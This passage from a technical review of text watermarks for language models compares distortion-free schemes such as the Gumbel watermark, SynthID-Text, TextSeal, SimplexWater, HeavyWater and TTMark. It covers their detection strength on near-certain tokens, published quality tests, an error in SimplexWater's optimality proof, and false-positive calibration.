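Sander and colleagues ran their main tests without masking because they considered repeated contexts rare when the watermark hashes at least three tokens. One of their experiments suggests that skipping masking isn't always safe. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, solve 5,000 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1, and kept the solutions that were finished, correct and free of long repetitions. They kept 48.0 per cent without a watermark, 48.2 per cent with SynthID-Text and 47.0 per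 cent with TextSeal, but only 39.8 per cent with the one-key Gumbel watermark. They attribute the drop to repetition loops. The Gumbel watermark leaves every next-token probability unchanged on average, but the model still produced about 400 fewer usable solutions with it than without a watermark, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

Apparently harmless changes can also break the per-token guarantee. One way to add randomness is to discard the chosen token when its R is low, since it then adds little to the score, and draw again at random. But unlikely tokens are almost never chosen with a low R, so the redraw mostly discards likely ones. Sander and colleagues show that redrawing whenever R is below 0.5 turns a 90:10 choice into 85.8:14.2. A cutoff of 0.5^p would discard all tokens at the same rate and restore the original odds.

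### "The distribution is unchanged, so the entropy problem is solved"

Distortion-free watermarks invite this argument, which runs from unchanged probabilities to unchanged quality, and from unchanged quality to a solution for low-entropy text.

The distortion-free claim about probabilities is true for single tokens when averaged over keys. With masking, it is also true for whole responses. It is false for any individual key, and for repeated queries unless the software remembers earlier responses.

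Preserving the probabilities of responses mostly preserves their quality. If a watermark leaves the probability of every whole response unchanged, it also leaves unchanged the probability of any property of a response, such as whether a program runs or a date is correct. In the earlier example of a 300-token program, the green list lowered the share of correct programs from 74 to 49 per cent. A watermark with the per-response guarantee leaves it at 74 per cent, averaged over keys. A particular key may do better or worse on a particular kind of program, and multiple answers to the same question will vary less. Sander and colleagues mention that brainstorming and generating several answers to pick the best may suffer.

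Distortion-free watermarking addresses quality but not the difficulty of detection. The 99:1 text still needs about 6,900 tokens under the Gumbel watermark, and the detection limits described earlier apply to every distortion-free scheme. These schemes also have fewer options than tilting ones, because they cannot strengthen the signal by allowing a few more errors.

As the token counts from 2023 showed, no distortion-free watermark works at a temperature of 0, because the output is fixed. Dathathri and colleagues state that SynthID-Text works with any temperature above 0 and any top-k setting of at least 2. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 to get consistent code or data therefore gets unmarked text.

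Anthropic's description of its own watermark is consistent with this. On its help page, Anthropic says the watermark doesn't change the quality or readability of Claude's responses. Anthropic also says that the watermark is sparser in factual passages and that detection doesn't work well on small samples.

A distortion-free watermark leaves unchanged the distribution produced by the provider's chosen decoding settings. Raising the temperature strengthens the signal and keeps the watermark formally distortion-free, but the higher temperature may make the text worse.

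### Tests of quality

Google tested SynthID-Text on real users before deploying it. It randomly sent equal numbers of Gemini queries to a watermarked and an unwatermarked model, then compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from the open model Gemma 7B-IT and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

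The Gemini trial is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about text where the next token is nearly certain. The published figures combine every kind of query, so a small loss confined to code would barely change them, and users' ratings can't reflect errors they don't notice.

Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal with Qwen3.5-27B on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6 per cent both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, it was 69.1 per cent with the watermark and 69.3 per cent without.

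Code was the exception. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Temperature | No watermark | TextSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.6 | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| HumanEval | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| MBPP | 0.6 | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | 1.0 | 49.3% | 48.5% |

On HumanEval, the model solved six fewer of the 164 problems with TextSeal than without it at each temperature. Sander and colleagues read the programs that failed only with the watermark and found that every one had a function that used a type such as `List[...]` but left out the line `from typing import List`, so the program didn't run. They describe this as a formatting slip rather than a failure of reasoning.

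To test whether the watermark was the cause, they repeated five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6, with five random seeds for the unwatermarked model and five secret keys for the watermarked one. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for the two code benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No watermark | TextSeal | TextSeal with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
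| MBPP | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |

The HumanEval gap disappeared, so the watermark probably doesn't make code worse on average. But without masking, the HumanEval scores varied more than twice as much between keys as the unwatermarked scores did between seeds. A guarantee averaged over keys allows this variation. Programs tend to open with the same few tokens, so an unlucky key could make the model skip the same import line in program after program. Sander and colleagues link the extra variation to repeated contexts, and it fell when they turned masking on, but five keys are too few to be sure. The repeat also differed from the first test, since scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were near 87 per cent instead of about 50.

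They also commissioned a human comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. By majority vote, the annotators preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the other answer in 620. The remaining 4,737 pairs (79 per cent) were ties. The difference was not significant overall or in any language.

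Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two things are equal, so Sander and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a gap of 5 percentage points or more. They could for the whole set and for every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed the standard. The ties are less reassuring than their number suggests, because in 1,157 of them a majority thought both answers were bad, and in 706 the three annotators all disagreed. The model was also told to write 50 to 150 words of plain prose, so the test didn't cover code or long documents.

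In the same experiment, readers couldn't tell watermarked and unwatermarked responses apart, but TextSeal's detector caught 63.3 per cent of the watermarked ones at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detection rate ranged from 51 per cent in Japanese to 83 per cent in Arabic.

### Which scheme gives the most signal

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, compared several watermarks by having models rewrite existing text. In their main test, Llama-3.2-3B rewrote 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Charles Dickens. They measured the strength of the watermark and how probable the new text was under another language model. With ordinary random sampling, the Gumbel watermark had the best trade-off between the two, followed by MorphMark and SynthID-Text. Beam search substantially improved the other schemes, but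 it does not work with the one-key Gumbel watermark because that scheme allows only one continuation at each step.

Dathathri and colleagues found the opposite order. In their tests with Gemma and Mistral models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark in texts of the same length, and its advantage was larger at lower temperatures. Both watermarks used masking, so the comparison isolated the effect of the sampling rule.

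The disagreement may come from the detectors. Sander and colleagues, who also rank SynthID-Text lower in the TextSeal paper, used ten layers and a z-test. They left out a trained detector that Google had proposed, because it offers no fixed false positive rate and they couldn't reproduce its results. The order is also inconsistent within their own data. On the mathematics solutions, the average strength of evidence was about the same for both watermarks, but the median p-value was about 10⁻⁹ for the Gumbel watermark and 10⁻¹² for SynthID-Text. Each group also gave first place to the design it had developed or built on, so the order of the two remains uncertain.

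On code, Fernandez and colleagues found that no scheme combined a high pass rate with a high detection rate. They had models rewrite the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, then ran each problem's tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the Gumbel watermark again had the best trade-off. SynthID-Text did well at moderate temperatures but failed at high ones, and the pass rates of the green list and SWEET fell more steeply as the watermark got stronger.

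The table shows their results for the Gumbel watermark at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detection rates cover only programs that passed the tests, because broken programs often contain repeated text that inflates the score.

| Llama model | Passed, temp. 1.0 | Detected | Passed, temp. 1.2 | Detected | Passed, temp. 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 59% | 1% | 44% | 7% | 16% | 29% |
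| 3B | 81% | 1% | 73% | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| 8B | 92% | 3% | 89% | 11% | 71% | 29% |
| 70B | 92% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the detector detected almost none of the watermarked programs. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased the detection rate for the 8-billion-parameter model to 29 per cent, but lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. The watermark was distortion-free throughout, so the drop came from the higher temperature. The 70-billion-parameter model's programs kept working at every temperature, but its next tokens were so nearly certain that the detector found none of the programs.

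These figures probably understate how well the Gumbel watermark can work on new code. Rewriting a finished program without changing what it does leaves less freedom than writing one. The programs were also short, averaging 180 tokens on HumanEval and 80 on MBPP. Even if every token were a fair choice, a program would need 64 tokens to reach an average z-score of 4, so even a much better detector would find very little evidence in an 80-token program made mostly of near-certain tokens.

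## Distortion-free schemes built for near-certain tokens

The Gumbel watermark and SynthID-Text leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, but their detectors have very little to measure when the odds between two tokens are 99:1. Three later schemes, STA-1, SimplexWater and HeavyWater, keep the distortion-free guarantee and are designed for such choices. STA-1 is a small change to the green list. The other two come from an optimisation problem whose worst case is a nearly certain token.

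### STA-1: a second draw for red tokens

Mao, Wei and colleagues proposed STA-1 in *A Watermark for Low-Entropy and Unbiased Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). Tsur and colleagues describe it as a resampling method that adapts the green list to low-entropy text.

1. The software splits the vocabulary into a green and a red list, as usual.
2. It draws a token from the model's unaltered distribution.
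3. If the token is green, the software keeps it. If the token is red, the software draws once more from the same distribution and keeps the second token, whatever its colour.

Let G be the total probability of the green tokens. A green token with probability p can come from the first draw, or from the second after a red first draw, so its probability becomes p + (1 − G)p. A red token can come only from the second draw, so its probability becomes (1 − G)p. Both cases fit the formula p(1 + g − G), where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. A single-layer SynthID-Text tournament has the same formula, so STA-1 has the same effect. Over many keys, g and G have the same average, γ, so the token's average probability is still p.

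Under this formula, no key can more than double a token's probability. In the earlier `import numpy as` example, about one user in 500 gets a wrong token with the worst key for STA-1, whereas every user gets one with the worst key for the Gumbel watermark.

The signal is very weak, however. When half the vocabulary is green, the average green share rises by a quarter of the probability that two draws produce different tokens. The rise is 12.5 percentage points for a 50:50 choice and 0.5 points for a 99:1 choice. The average z-score reaches 4 after 256 tokens for the 50:50 choice and after about 163,000 for the 99:1 choice. The latter is nearly 12 times as many as the ordinary green list requires with a bonus of 2.

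### Sampling as a transport problem

Part of the weakness comes from writing the unlikely token when it doesn't help detection. In the 99:1 choice, A is the likely token and B the unlikely one. With half the vocabulary green, the four ways of colouring A and B are equally likely. The table gives the chance of writing B under each colouring, for STA-1 and for the best rule that still writes B 1 per cent of the time overall.

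| Green tokens | Chance of B, STA-1 | Chance of B, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 0% |
| A only | 0.01% | 0% |
| B only | 1.99% | 4% |
| Neither | 1% | 0% |

Under the best rule, the model writes B only when this replaces a red token with a green one. The green share is then 25 + 25 + 1 = 51 per cent. This increase of 1 percentage point is twice STA-1's.

Tsur and colleagues extend this idea to a whole vocabulary. At each position, the key selects one of k equally likely random values, and a table fixed in advance gives every token a score for every value. A sampling rule is a second table of the same size, which divides each token's probability among the random values. Each token's row must sum to its probability, which keeps the watermark distortion-free, and each random value's column must sum to 1/k, because the values are equally likely.

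Finding the division with the highest average score is an optimal transport problem. In the textbook version, a company looks for the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to shops. Here the goods are probability, the tokens are the warehouses, the random values are the shops, and the cost of each shipment is minus the score.

Solving such a problem exactly for every token would be slow, so the software uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a close approximation.

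1. It gives every pair of a token and a random value the weight e^(f/ε), where f is the pair's score and ε is a small constant.
2. It rescales each row to add up to the token's probability.
3. It rescales each column to add up to 1/k, which slightly disturbs the rows.
4. It repeats the two rescalings until both sets of sums are correct to within a small tolerance.

The software then takes the column for the random value the key selected, multiplies it by k to get probabilities, and samples the next token from them. A smaller ε gives a plan closer to the best one but takes longer. Tsur and colleagues used an ε of 0.05 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Their detector recovers the random values, looks up each token's score and averages the scores, so it doesn't need the model or the plan.

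### The worst-case gap

The detector doesn't know the next-token distributions, so one score table has to serve for all of them. Tsur and colleagues judge a table by its detection gap, the average score with the watermark minus the average without it. They look for the table with the largest gap in the worst case:

gap = max over score tables, min over distributions, max over sampling plans, of (average score with the watermark − average score without it)

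The minimum covers every distribution whose top token has a probability of at most λ, where λ is at least one half. It occurs when there are two possible tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Any other distribution in the range is a mixture of such two-token distributions, and mixing their best plans gives a valid plan for it, so its gap is at least the average of theirs. With λ = 0.99, the worst case is a 99:1 choice between two tokens.

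### Yes/no scores and error-correcting codes

If every score is 0 or 1, as with the green list, each token has a row of k zeros and ones. Tsur and colleagues derive that the gap for two tokens whose rows differ in d places is (1 − λ)d/k. The best table would be the one whose two most similar rows differ in as many places as possible.

Designers of error-correcting codes have long worked on the same problem. They represent each message by a string of digits and keep the strings far apart, so that a few flipped digits cannot turn one message into another. The Plotkin bound, from 1960, limits how far apart m strings can be. In any one column, at most m²/4 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs can have different digits, so the average pair differs in at most a fraction m/(2(m − 1)) of its places. The closest pair can't do better than the average. Inserting this fraction into the formula gives a maximum gap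 of

m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1))

which is slightly more than (1 − λ)/2 for a large vocabulary.

The simplex code reaches the Plotkin bound, and all its strings except the all-zero one contain the same number of ones, according to the Error Correction Zoo. SimplexWater uses this code as its score table. To find a score, the software writes the token's number and the random value in binary and counts the places where both have a 1. The score is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, token 5 (101) and random value 3 (011) both have a 1 in only one place, so the score is 1. Tsur and colleagues conclude that SimplexWater is optimal among all watermarks whose scores are either 0 or 1.

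### An error in the optimality proof

At 99:1, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 0.005, but the table of four colourings gives 0.01. The larger figure is correct.

The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a plan that selects the unlikely token whenever it is the only one with a score of 1. For two typical rows of the simplex code, this happens for about a quarter of the random values, so the unlikely token needs a probability of at least 25 per cent. At 1 per cent the plan is impossible, and the formula derived from it doesn't apply. The appendix treats two exceptional cases separately but omits this one.

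The correct limit is easy to find. Writing the unlikely token instead of the likely one can add at most 1 to the score, so the gap is at most

(1 − λ) × (1 + a − b)

where a and b are the shares of ones in the rows of the likely and the unlikely token. Exchanging the two tokens' roles reverses the sign of a − b. Whatever the table, one of the two orders therefore has a gap of at most 1 − λ, or 0.01 at 99:1.

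SimplexWater has a gap of 0.01 for almost every pair of tokens, because their rows have equal numbers of ones. Pairs that include token 0 have a gap of about 0.005, because its row is all zeros. SimplexWater's worst case is therefore close to what the paper states, but a yes/no table without the all-zero row guarantees a gap twice the supposed maximum.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs 15 binary digits, which provide 32,768 rows, so the all-zero row can be left out. With this change, the simplex code reaches the correct limit whenever the unlikely token has a probability of a quarter or less. The optimality claim therefore holds for lopsided choices in this amended form, but not as Tsur and colleagues state it. They repeated the claim unchanged on their NeurIPS 2025 poster.

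The amended claim still applies only to schemes with a fixed score table, uniform random values and a detector that averages scores. To reach the lowest possible miss rate, a scheme must adapt the random values to the model's distribution. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller stand-in model to do this, whereas SimplexWater's detector needs no model.

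The gap also takes no account of noise. SimplexWater's score has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in unwatermarked text, so a gap of 0.01 gives an average z-score of 0.02√T. It reaches 4 after 40,000 tokens, compared with about 6,900 for the Gumbel watermark. (The paper's formula would imply 160,000.)

Suppose instead that only 1 per cent of the entries in the score table were ones. The gap at 99:1 would hardly change, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.1, and about 1,600 tokens would be enough. Fair choices would also take about 1,600 tokens with this table, compared with 64 for SimplexWater.

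### HeavyWater: a few very large scores

A table with many small scores and a few very large ones can combine some advantages of both designs. Tsur and colleagues first tried a simplex code with more than two score levels, but it improved detection only marginally and took more memory. HeavyWater instead fills the table once, before any text is generated, with random draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are more common than in a normal distribution.

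The proof that this helps is easiest to follow with two tokens. For each random value, subtract the likely token's score from the unlikely token's, then sort the random values by this difference. The best plan writes the unlikely token on the top 1 − λ of them and the likely token on the others. The gap is therefore 1 − λ times the average difference within that top share. As the number of random values grows, the sorted differences approach the quantiles of the underlying distribution, and the gap approaches

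∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − λ to u = 1

where Q(u) is the value that a share u of the differences fall below. The differences are symmetric around zero, so the middle of the range cancels and the integral from λ to 1 gives the same result. At 99:1, only the largest 1 per cent of differences matter, and a heavy tail makes these larger.

The next table compares several score distributions by calculation, using an average z-score of 4 and the same normal approximation as before. The lognormal scores are e raised to a normal random number with a standard deviation of 1.

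| Scores | Tokens at 50:50 | Tokens at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, STA-1 | 256 | 163,000 |
| Yes/no, SimplexWater | 64 | 40,000 |
| Normal | 50 | 11,300 |
| Gumbel | 55 | 8,400 |
| Lognormal | 100 | 3,900 |

When the odds between two tokens are 99:1, lognormal scores need less than half as many tokens for detection as Gumbel scores. When the odds are even, they need nearly twice as many, because half the differences count and the extreme ones matter less. The best distribution therefore depends on how entropy is spread across a text. Even at 99:1, lognormal scores need almost ten times the 404 tokens possible under Chen and colleagues' ceiling.

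Of the distributions that Tsur and colleagues compared, a gamma distribution had the largest worst-case gap. HeavyWater uses lognormal scores instead because they were the easiest to detect in real text. Tsur and colleagues' proof assumes that large scores become rare at least exponentially fast, which is not true of the lognormal. The limit still holds because it requires only a finite average, but the paper's additional guarantee for tables of limited size doesn't cover HeavyWater.

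The experiments used 1,024 random values, so the top 1 per cent contains about ten of them. If the unlikely token has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the corresponding top share contains about one value. The signal from a particular pair of near-certain tokens then depends heavily on which scores happened to be in the table.

### How the Gumbel watermark fits in

When the scores are continuous and the table is large, every optimal plan of this kind assigns each token a handicap. For each random value, the software subtracts each token's handicap from its score and writes the token with the highest result. The handicaps are set so that the software chooses each token with the probability the model gives it.

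If the scores come from a Gumbel distribution, the handicap is −ln p, where p is the token's probability. The software then writes the token with the largest value of f + ln p. This is the Gumbel watermark in another notation. That watermark picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where R is a keyed number between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms twice, with a change of sign each time, turns R^(1/p) into

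−ln(−ln R) + ln p

without changing which token is largest, and −ln(−ln R) follows a Gumbel distribution. Tsur and colleagues prove that the transport plan converges to this rule as the number of random values grows.

The equivalence concerns the sampling rule. A detector that averages the Gumbel scores differs slightly from Aaronson's, which uses −ln(1 − R), so the table gives 8,400 tokens instead of 6,900. In watermarked text, the average Gumbel score rises by exactly the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution.

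### Tilting and its price

SimplexWater and HeavyWater are distortion-free by default. A provider who wants a stronger signal can tilt them by multiplying the probability of each high-scoring token by 1 + δ and that of each low-scoring token by 1 − δ, then rescaling. Here δ is between 0 and 1 and is not the green list's bonus. For SimplexWater, a high score is 1 and a low score is 0. HeavyWater's scores average zero, and positive scores count as high and negative scores as low.

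Take the 99:1 choice with SimplexWater. When only the unlikely token has a score of 1, the untilted plan writes it 4 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.2, this rises to

0.04 × 1.2 / (0.04 × 1.2 + 0.96 × 0.8) = 5.9 per cent

In the other three cases, the likely token has probability 1 under the plan, so rescaling changes nothing. The unlikely token's average probability therefore rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The table shows how the signal grows with the distortion.

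| Watermark | Average chance of the unlikely token | Tokens for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SimplexWater, untilted | 1.0% | 40,000 |
| SimplexWater, δ = 0.2 | 1.5% | 18,500 |
| SimplexWater, δ = 0.41 | 2.3% | 7,800 |
| SimplexWater, δ = 0.5 | 2.8% | 5,200 |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 2.3% | 13,800 |

At the same level of distortion, tilted SimplexWater needs a little over half as much text as the green list. But if the unlikely token is a mistake, this tilt makes it 2.3 times as common, exactly as the green list does. Tilting removes the distortion-free guarantee, and with it the protection for code and facts.

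Tsur and colleagues plot this trade-off for generated text. One axis shows the strength of the evidence, measured as −log₁₀ of the p-value, so 3 means a p-value of 0.001. The other shows cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the watermarked tokens under the original model. SimplexWater gives stronger evidence than the green list for the same distortion. HeavyWater gives the strongest evidence among the distortion-free schemes. A small tilt considerably increases the evidence for both new schemes.

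### Tests on three open models

The tests used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions from Finance-QA and complete code from the LCC dataset. The baselines were the green list, the Gumbel watermark, the inverse-transform watermark, SynthID-Text with 15 layers and the Correlated Channel watermark. The last, an earlier scheme by some of the same researchers, divides the vocabulary into several lists and gives each token a yes/no score based on whether its list matches a shared random number. All schemes used the same light truncation, a top-p of 0.999.

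Tsur and colleagues found that, with Llama 2 on Finance-QA, SimplexWater and HeavyWater needed the fewest tokens of the untilted schemes they tested to reach an average p-value of 0.001.

In another test, on code from Llama 2, they kept the green list's method of hashing earlier tokens but replaced its scores and sampling rule with their own. The evidence was up to 250 per cent greater than for a green list with a bonus of 2, and distortion was lower. On this scale, an increase that large would turn a p-value of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million. Since the evidence grows roughly in proportion to length, reaching the same p-value would take about two sevenths as much text.

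The results are more mixed on four tasks from WaterBench, a benchmark for watermark quality. Each cell of the next table gives the quality score, followed by the evidence. The quality score measures overlap with a reference text for long answers and news summaries, and agreement with the correct answer for the two knowledge tasks.

| Task | No watermark | HeavyWater | SimplexWater | Gumbel | Green list, bonus of 3 |
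|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 21.0 | 21.5; 8.1 | 21.9; 5.0 | 21.2; 8.0 | 21.2; 7.1 |
| Recalling facts | 5.5 | 5.7; 1.6 | 5.7; 1.0 | 5.7; 1.1 | 5.8; 0.9 |
| Understanding concepts | 30.5 | 32.6; 0.3 | 31.5; 0.9 | 33.4; 0.4 | 33.8; 0.3 |
| News summaries | 26.4 | 25.7; 3.5 | 25.9; 2.7 | 25.7; 3.2 | 25.7; 3.8 |

HeavyWater scores only slightly higher than the Gumbel watermark on long answers, and the green list with its strong bonus beats both on summaries. No scheme produced useful evidence on the two knowledge tasks, where the correct answer leaves little choice. HeavyWater's score of 1.6 for recalling facts corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, and its score of 0.3 for concepts is about what unwatermarked text would give.

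The quality scores show no clear damage, but they are too noisy to rule it out. Every watermark in the table appears to improve the answers about concepts, and the strongly biased green list appears to improve them most. The paper's table also lists three of the green list's gains as losses.

None of these four tasks involves code, but the poster adds a coding test and reports the share of problems solved at least once in five or ten attempts.

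| Problems solved | No watermark | Green list | Gumbel | SimplexWater | HeavyWater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 attempts | 20.7% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Within 10 attempts | 28.1% | 23.2% | 25.6% | 25.3% | 27.8% |

SimplexWater ranked first with five attempts and next to last with ten, which suggests that differences of two or three points are mostly chance. All four watermarks scored below the unwatermarked model at ten attempts. That could also be chance, but distortion-free schemes can make repeated answers more alike, which makes extra attempts less useful.

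To test robustness, Tsur and colleagues changed all text to lower case, misspelled one word in ten, or replaced one character in twenty with its neighbour on the keyboard. They compared their schemes with the Gumbel watermark and a green list with a bonus of 1, on the unedited text and on each edited version. Their schemes had the strongest evidence in three of these four comparisons. The edits leave the wording and word order alone, so the results don't show how well the schemes would survive paraphrasing.

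With Llama 2 7B, SimplexWater, HeavyWater and SynthID-Text added about 30 per cent to generation time, compared with about 10 per cent for the Gumbel watermark, the inverse transform and the green list. Stronger truncation would leave fewer tokens and so shorten the Sinkhorn calculation.

### Heavy tails and false positives

The z-test assumes that the total score of unwatermarked text is roughly normal. This becomes true as the text gets longer, but slowly when scores are heavy-tailed, because a few tokens can have very large scores by chance. Yes/no scores largely avoid this problem.

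Tsur and colleagues reply that the normal approximation was very accurate at 300 tokens. But in a rough calculation for lognormal scores with the shape used above, correcting for skew raises a nominal false positive rate of 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent at 300 tokens and 0.8 per cent at 50. The error is proportionally larger further into the tail, where a nominal p-value of 1 in 100 million becomes about 5 in a million at 300 tokens. A less skewed lognormal would need a smaller correction.

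The comparison with the Gumbel watermark is sensitive to this problem, because Tsur and colleagues calculated Gumbel's p-values from the exact distribution and HeavyWater's from the z-test. On long answers, HeavyWater led by only 8.09 to 8.01, and a small error in its p-values could reverse that order. They found the same ranking when they measured the share of responses detected at fixed false positive rates, down to one in a million. But they set those thresholds on the same p-values and did not count false alarms on human text, so this check would not expose a calibration error.

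Repetition makes the problem worse, and it can also inflate the green list's count. Most of the experiments avoided this by using a counter to produce a fresh random value for every token. When a detector hashes the preceding tokens instead, a repeated phrase gets the same score each time. According to *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), these repeated scores undermine control of the false positive rate, and discarding them often improves detection.

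With heavy tails, one repeated phrase can be enough to cause a false positive. In a 300-token text, a total score of 69 standard deviations gives a z-score of 4. If the token that completes a phrase scores 14 standard deviations, five uses of the phrase contribute 70. Under the lognormal above, a score this high occurs nearly three times in 10,000 draws, which is several times the nominal false positive rate at z = 4.

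A provider can correct most of this. The detector can count each context only once. It can also replace the normal approximation with a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the tokens in the text and records how often their total is at least as high as the one observed. Estimating very small p-values would require a very large number of simulations or a more precise formula.

Tsur and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes perfect random values. They tested SimplexWater with several hash functions and context lengths, and report that context length made a negligible difference. Their account of the hash functions is inconsistent, since they describe a significant effect in the text but consistent performance in the chart's caption.

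### Hidden errors and newer models

Cross-entropy can miss the damage that matters most in near-certain text. A wrong token with a probability of 1 per cent has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Writing it once in a 300-token program raises the average by only about 0.015 nats, even if the program no longer runs. Tsur and colleagues accept that such measures may not reflect quality, so they added the WaterBench tasks. For the untilted schemes, the distortion-free guarantee is stronger evidence than either measure. For the tilted ones, the coding results would have to show how many programs break at each δ, but the poster gives only one pair of figures for each watermark.

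The models are also a limitation. Llama 2 dates from 2023, none of the three has more than 8 billion parameters, and post-trained reasoning models often give their top token a higher probability. For those models, 99:1 choices would matter less than 99.9:0.1 choices, which a table of 1,024 random values handles poorly. Another reason for caution is that Lattimore's heavy-tailed score for the Gumbel watermark did slightly worse than the usual score on real language, although HeavyWater changes the sampling rule as well as the score.

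*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026), which shares three designers with HeavyWater, combines optimal transport with an error-correcting code to hide messages of one to four bytes in 300 tokens. Its tests include a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Because the aim is to carry a message, they don't test HeavyWater itself, and the shared designers mean they aren't independent. The paper also gives a limit for distortion-free watermarks that carry messages. If every choice is a fair one between two tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary, and the detector doesn't know which two, each token can carry at most about 0.28 bits of the message, although the choice itself has one bit of entropy.

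## Watermarking several tokens together

HeavyWater and the other schemes described so far usually score each token separately, so near-certain tokens add a lot of noise and very little signal. Another approach is to treat several tokens as a single choice, which can be uncertain even when each token is nearly certain. If every token is a 99:1 choice, the most likely sequence has a probability of 98 per cent for two tokens, but only 50 per cent for 69 tokens.

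Pooling tokens leaves the entropy unchanged but makes better use of it, because the detector adds up fewer noisy scores. Marking the 69 tokens one by one with the Gumbel watermark raises the total score by about 3.3, with a chance variation of 8.3. If the watermark could treat the whole sequence as one choice, the single score would rise by about 3.6, with a chance variation of 1.

To watermark several tokens together, the software would need the probability of every possible sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion pairs, so every practical scheme needs a shortcut.

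### TTMark: two tokens at a time

Chen and colleagues built TTMark, short for Tandem Token Watermark, to mark pairs of neighbouring tokens. The probability of a pair is the probability of its first token times the probability of the second token given the first. Computing these probabilities would ordinarily require running the model once for each possible first token, but TTMark computes them in one pass.

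1. It runs the model and applies the temperature and truncation settings, which leave a small number m of candidates for the first token.
2. It places all m candidates after the text and runs the model on them together. A mask prevents the candidates from influencing one another, so the model predicts a separate continuation for each.
3. It truncates each of these predictions in the same way and multiplies the probabilities to get the distribution over pairs.
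4. It applies an existing distortion-free watermark to this distribution, as if each pair were one token from a much larger vocabulary, and writes the chosen pair.
5. It discards the model's stored calculations for the other candidates and moves on to the next pair.

The watermark leaves the probability of each pair unchanged when averaged over keys.

To estimate the benefit, suppose that the average signal from one choice, in standard deviations, is a constant a times its entropy. If each token has entropy h, marking T tokens separately gives an average z-score of

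z = T × ah / √T = ah√T

With pairs, there are half as many scores, but each choice has twice the entropy:

z = (T/2) × 2ah / √(T/2) = ah√(2T)

The z-score therefore rises by a factor of √2, and the detector needs half as much text. Blocks of r tokens would raise the z-score by a factor of √r, as long as the approximation holds.

The approximation is very good for near-certain text. With the Gumbel watermark and 99:1 choices, the average z-score reaches 4 after about 6,900 tokens when they are watermarked singly, 3,400 in pairs and 2,300 in blocks of three. The approximation can fail when the choices are more even. Under STA-1, which has only yes/no scores, pairing raises the z-score by 40 per cent at 99:1 but by only 6 per cent at 50:50.

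Chen and colleagues also prove that pairing never lowers the ceiling on the signal from distortion-free token scores. For the 99:1 text, pairing reduces the minimum length implied by the ceiling from 404 tokens to about 265. The theorem compares only ceilings, so it doesn't guarantee that pairing improves every watermark.

### TTMark's results

The main test added pairing to three distortion-free watermarks: SynthID-Text, ENS-DiPmark and ENS-MCMark. The last two each combine several simpler watermarks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated text from C4, a collection of web pages, with temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. The table gives the share of texts detected at a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, about a third of the rate for z = 4.

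| Watermark | 200 tokens, single | 200 tokens, pairs | 200 tokens, threes | 400 tokens, single | 400 tokens, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS-DiPmark | 23.9% | 47.2% | 63.0% | 46.8% | 81.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 50.3% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 97.7% |
| ENS-MCMark | 54.0% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.5% |

These results fit the √2 estimate well. If pairing halves the text needed, 200 tokens marked in pairs should be about as easy to detect as 400 marked singly. These two detection rates are almost equal for ENS-DiPmark and ENS-MCMark, and 7 points apart for SynthID-Text.

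Detection was much harder under stricter decoding settings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote book reports with the settings its developers recommend (a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20), which left an average of only about 1.4 candidates for each token and 1.9 for each pair. At the same false positive rate, pairing raised detection from 8 to 20 per cent for SynthID-Text, from 5 to 28 per cent for ENS-MCMark and from 0 to 2 per cent for ENS-DiPmark. Even with pairing, the detector missed at least 72 per cent of the texts.

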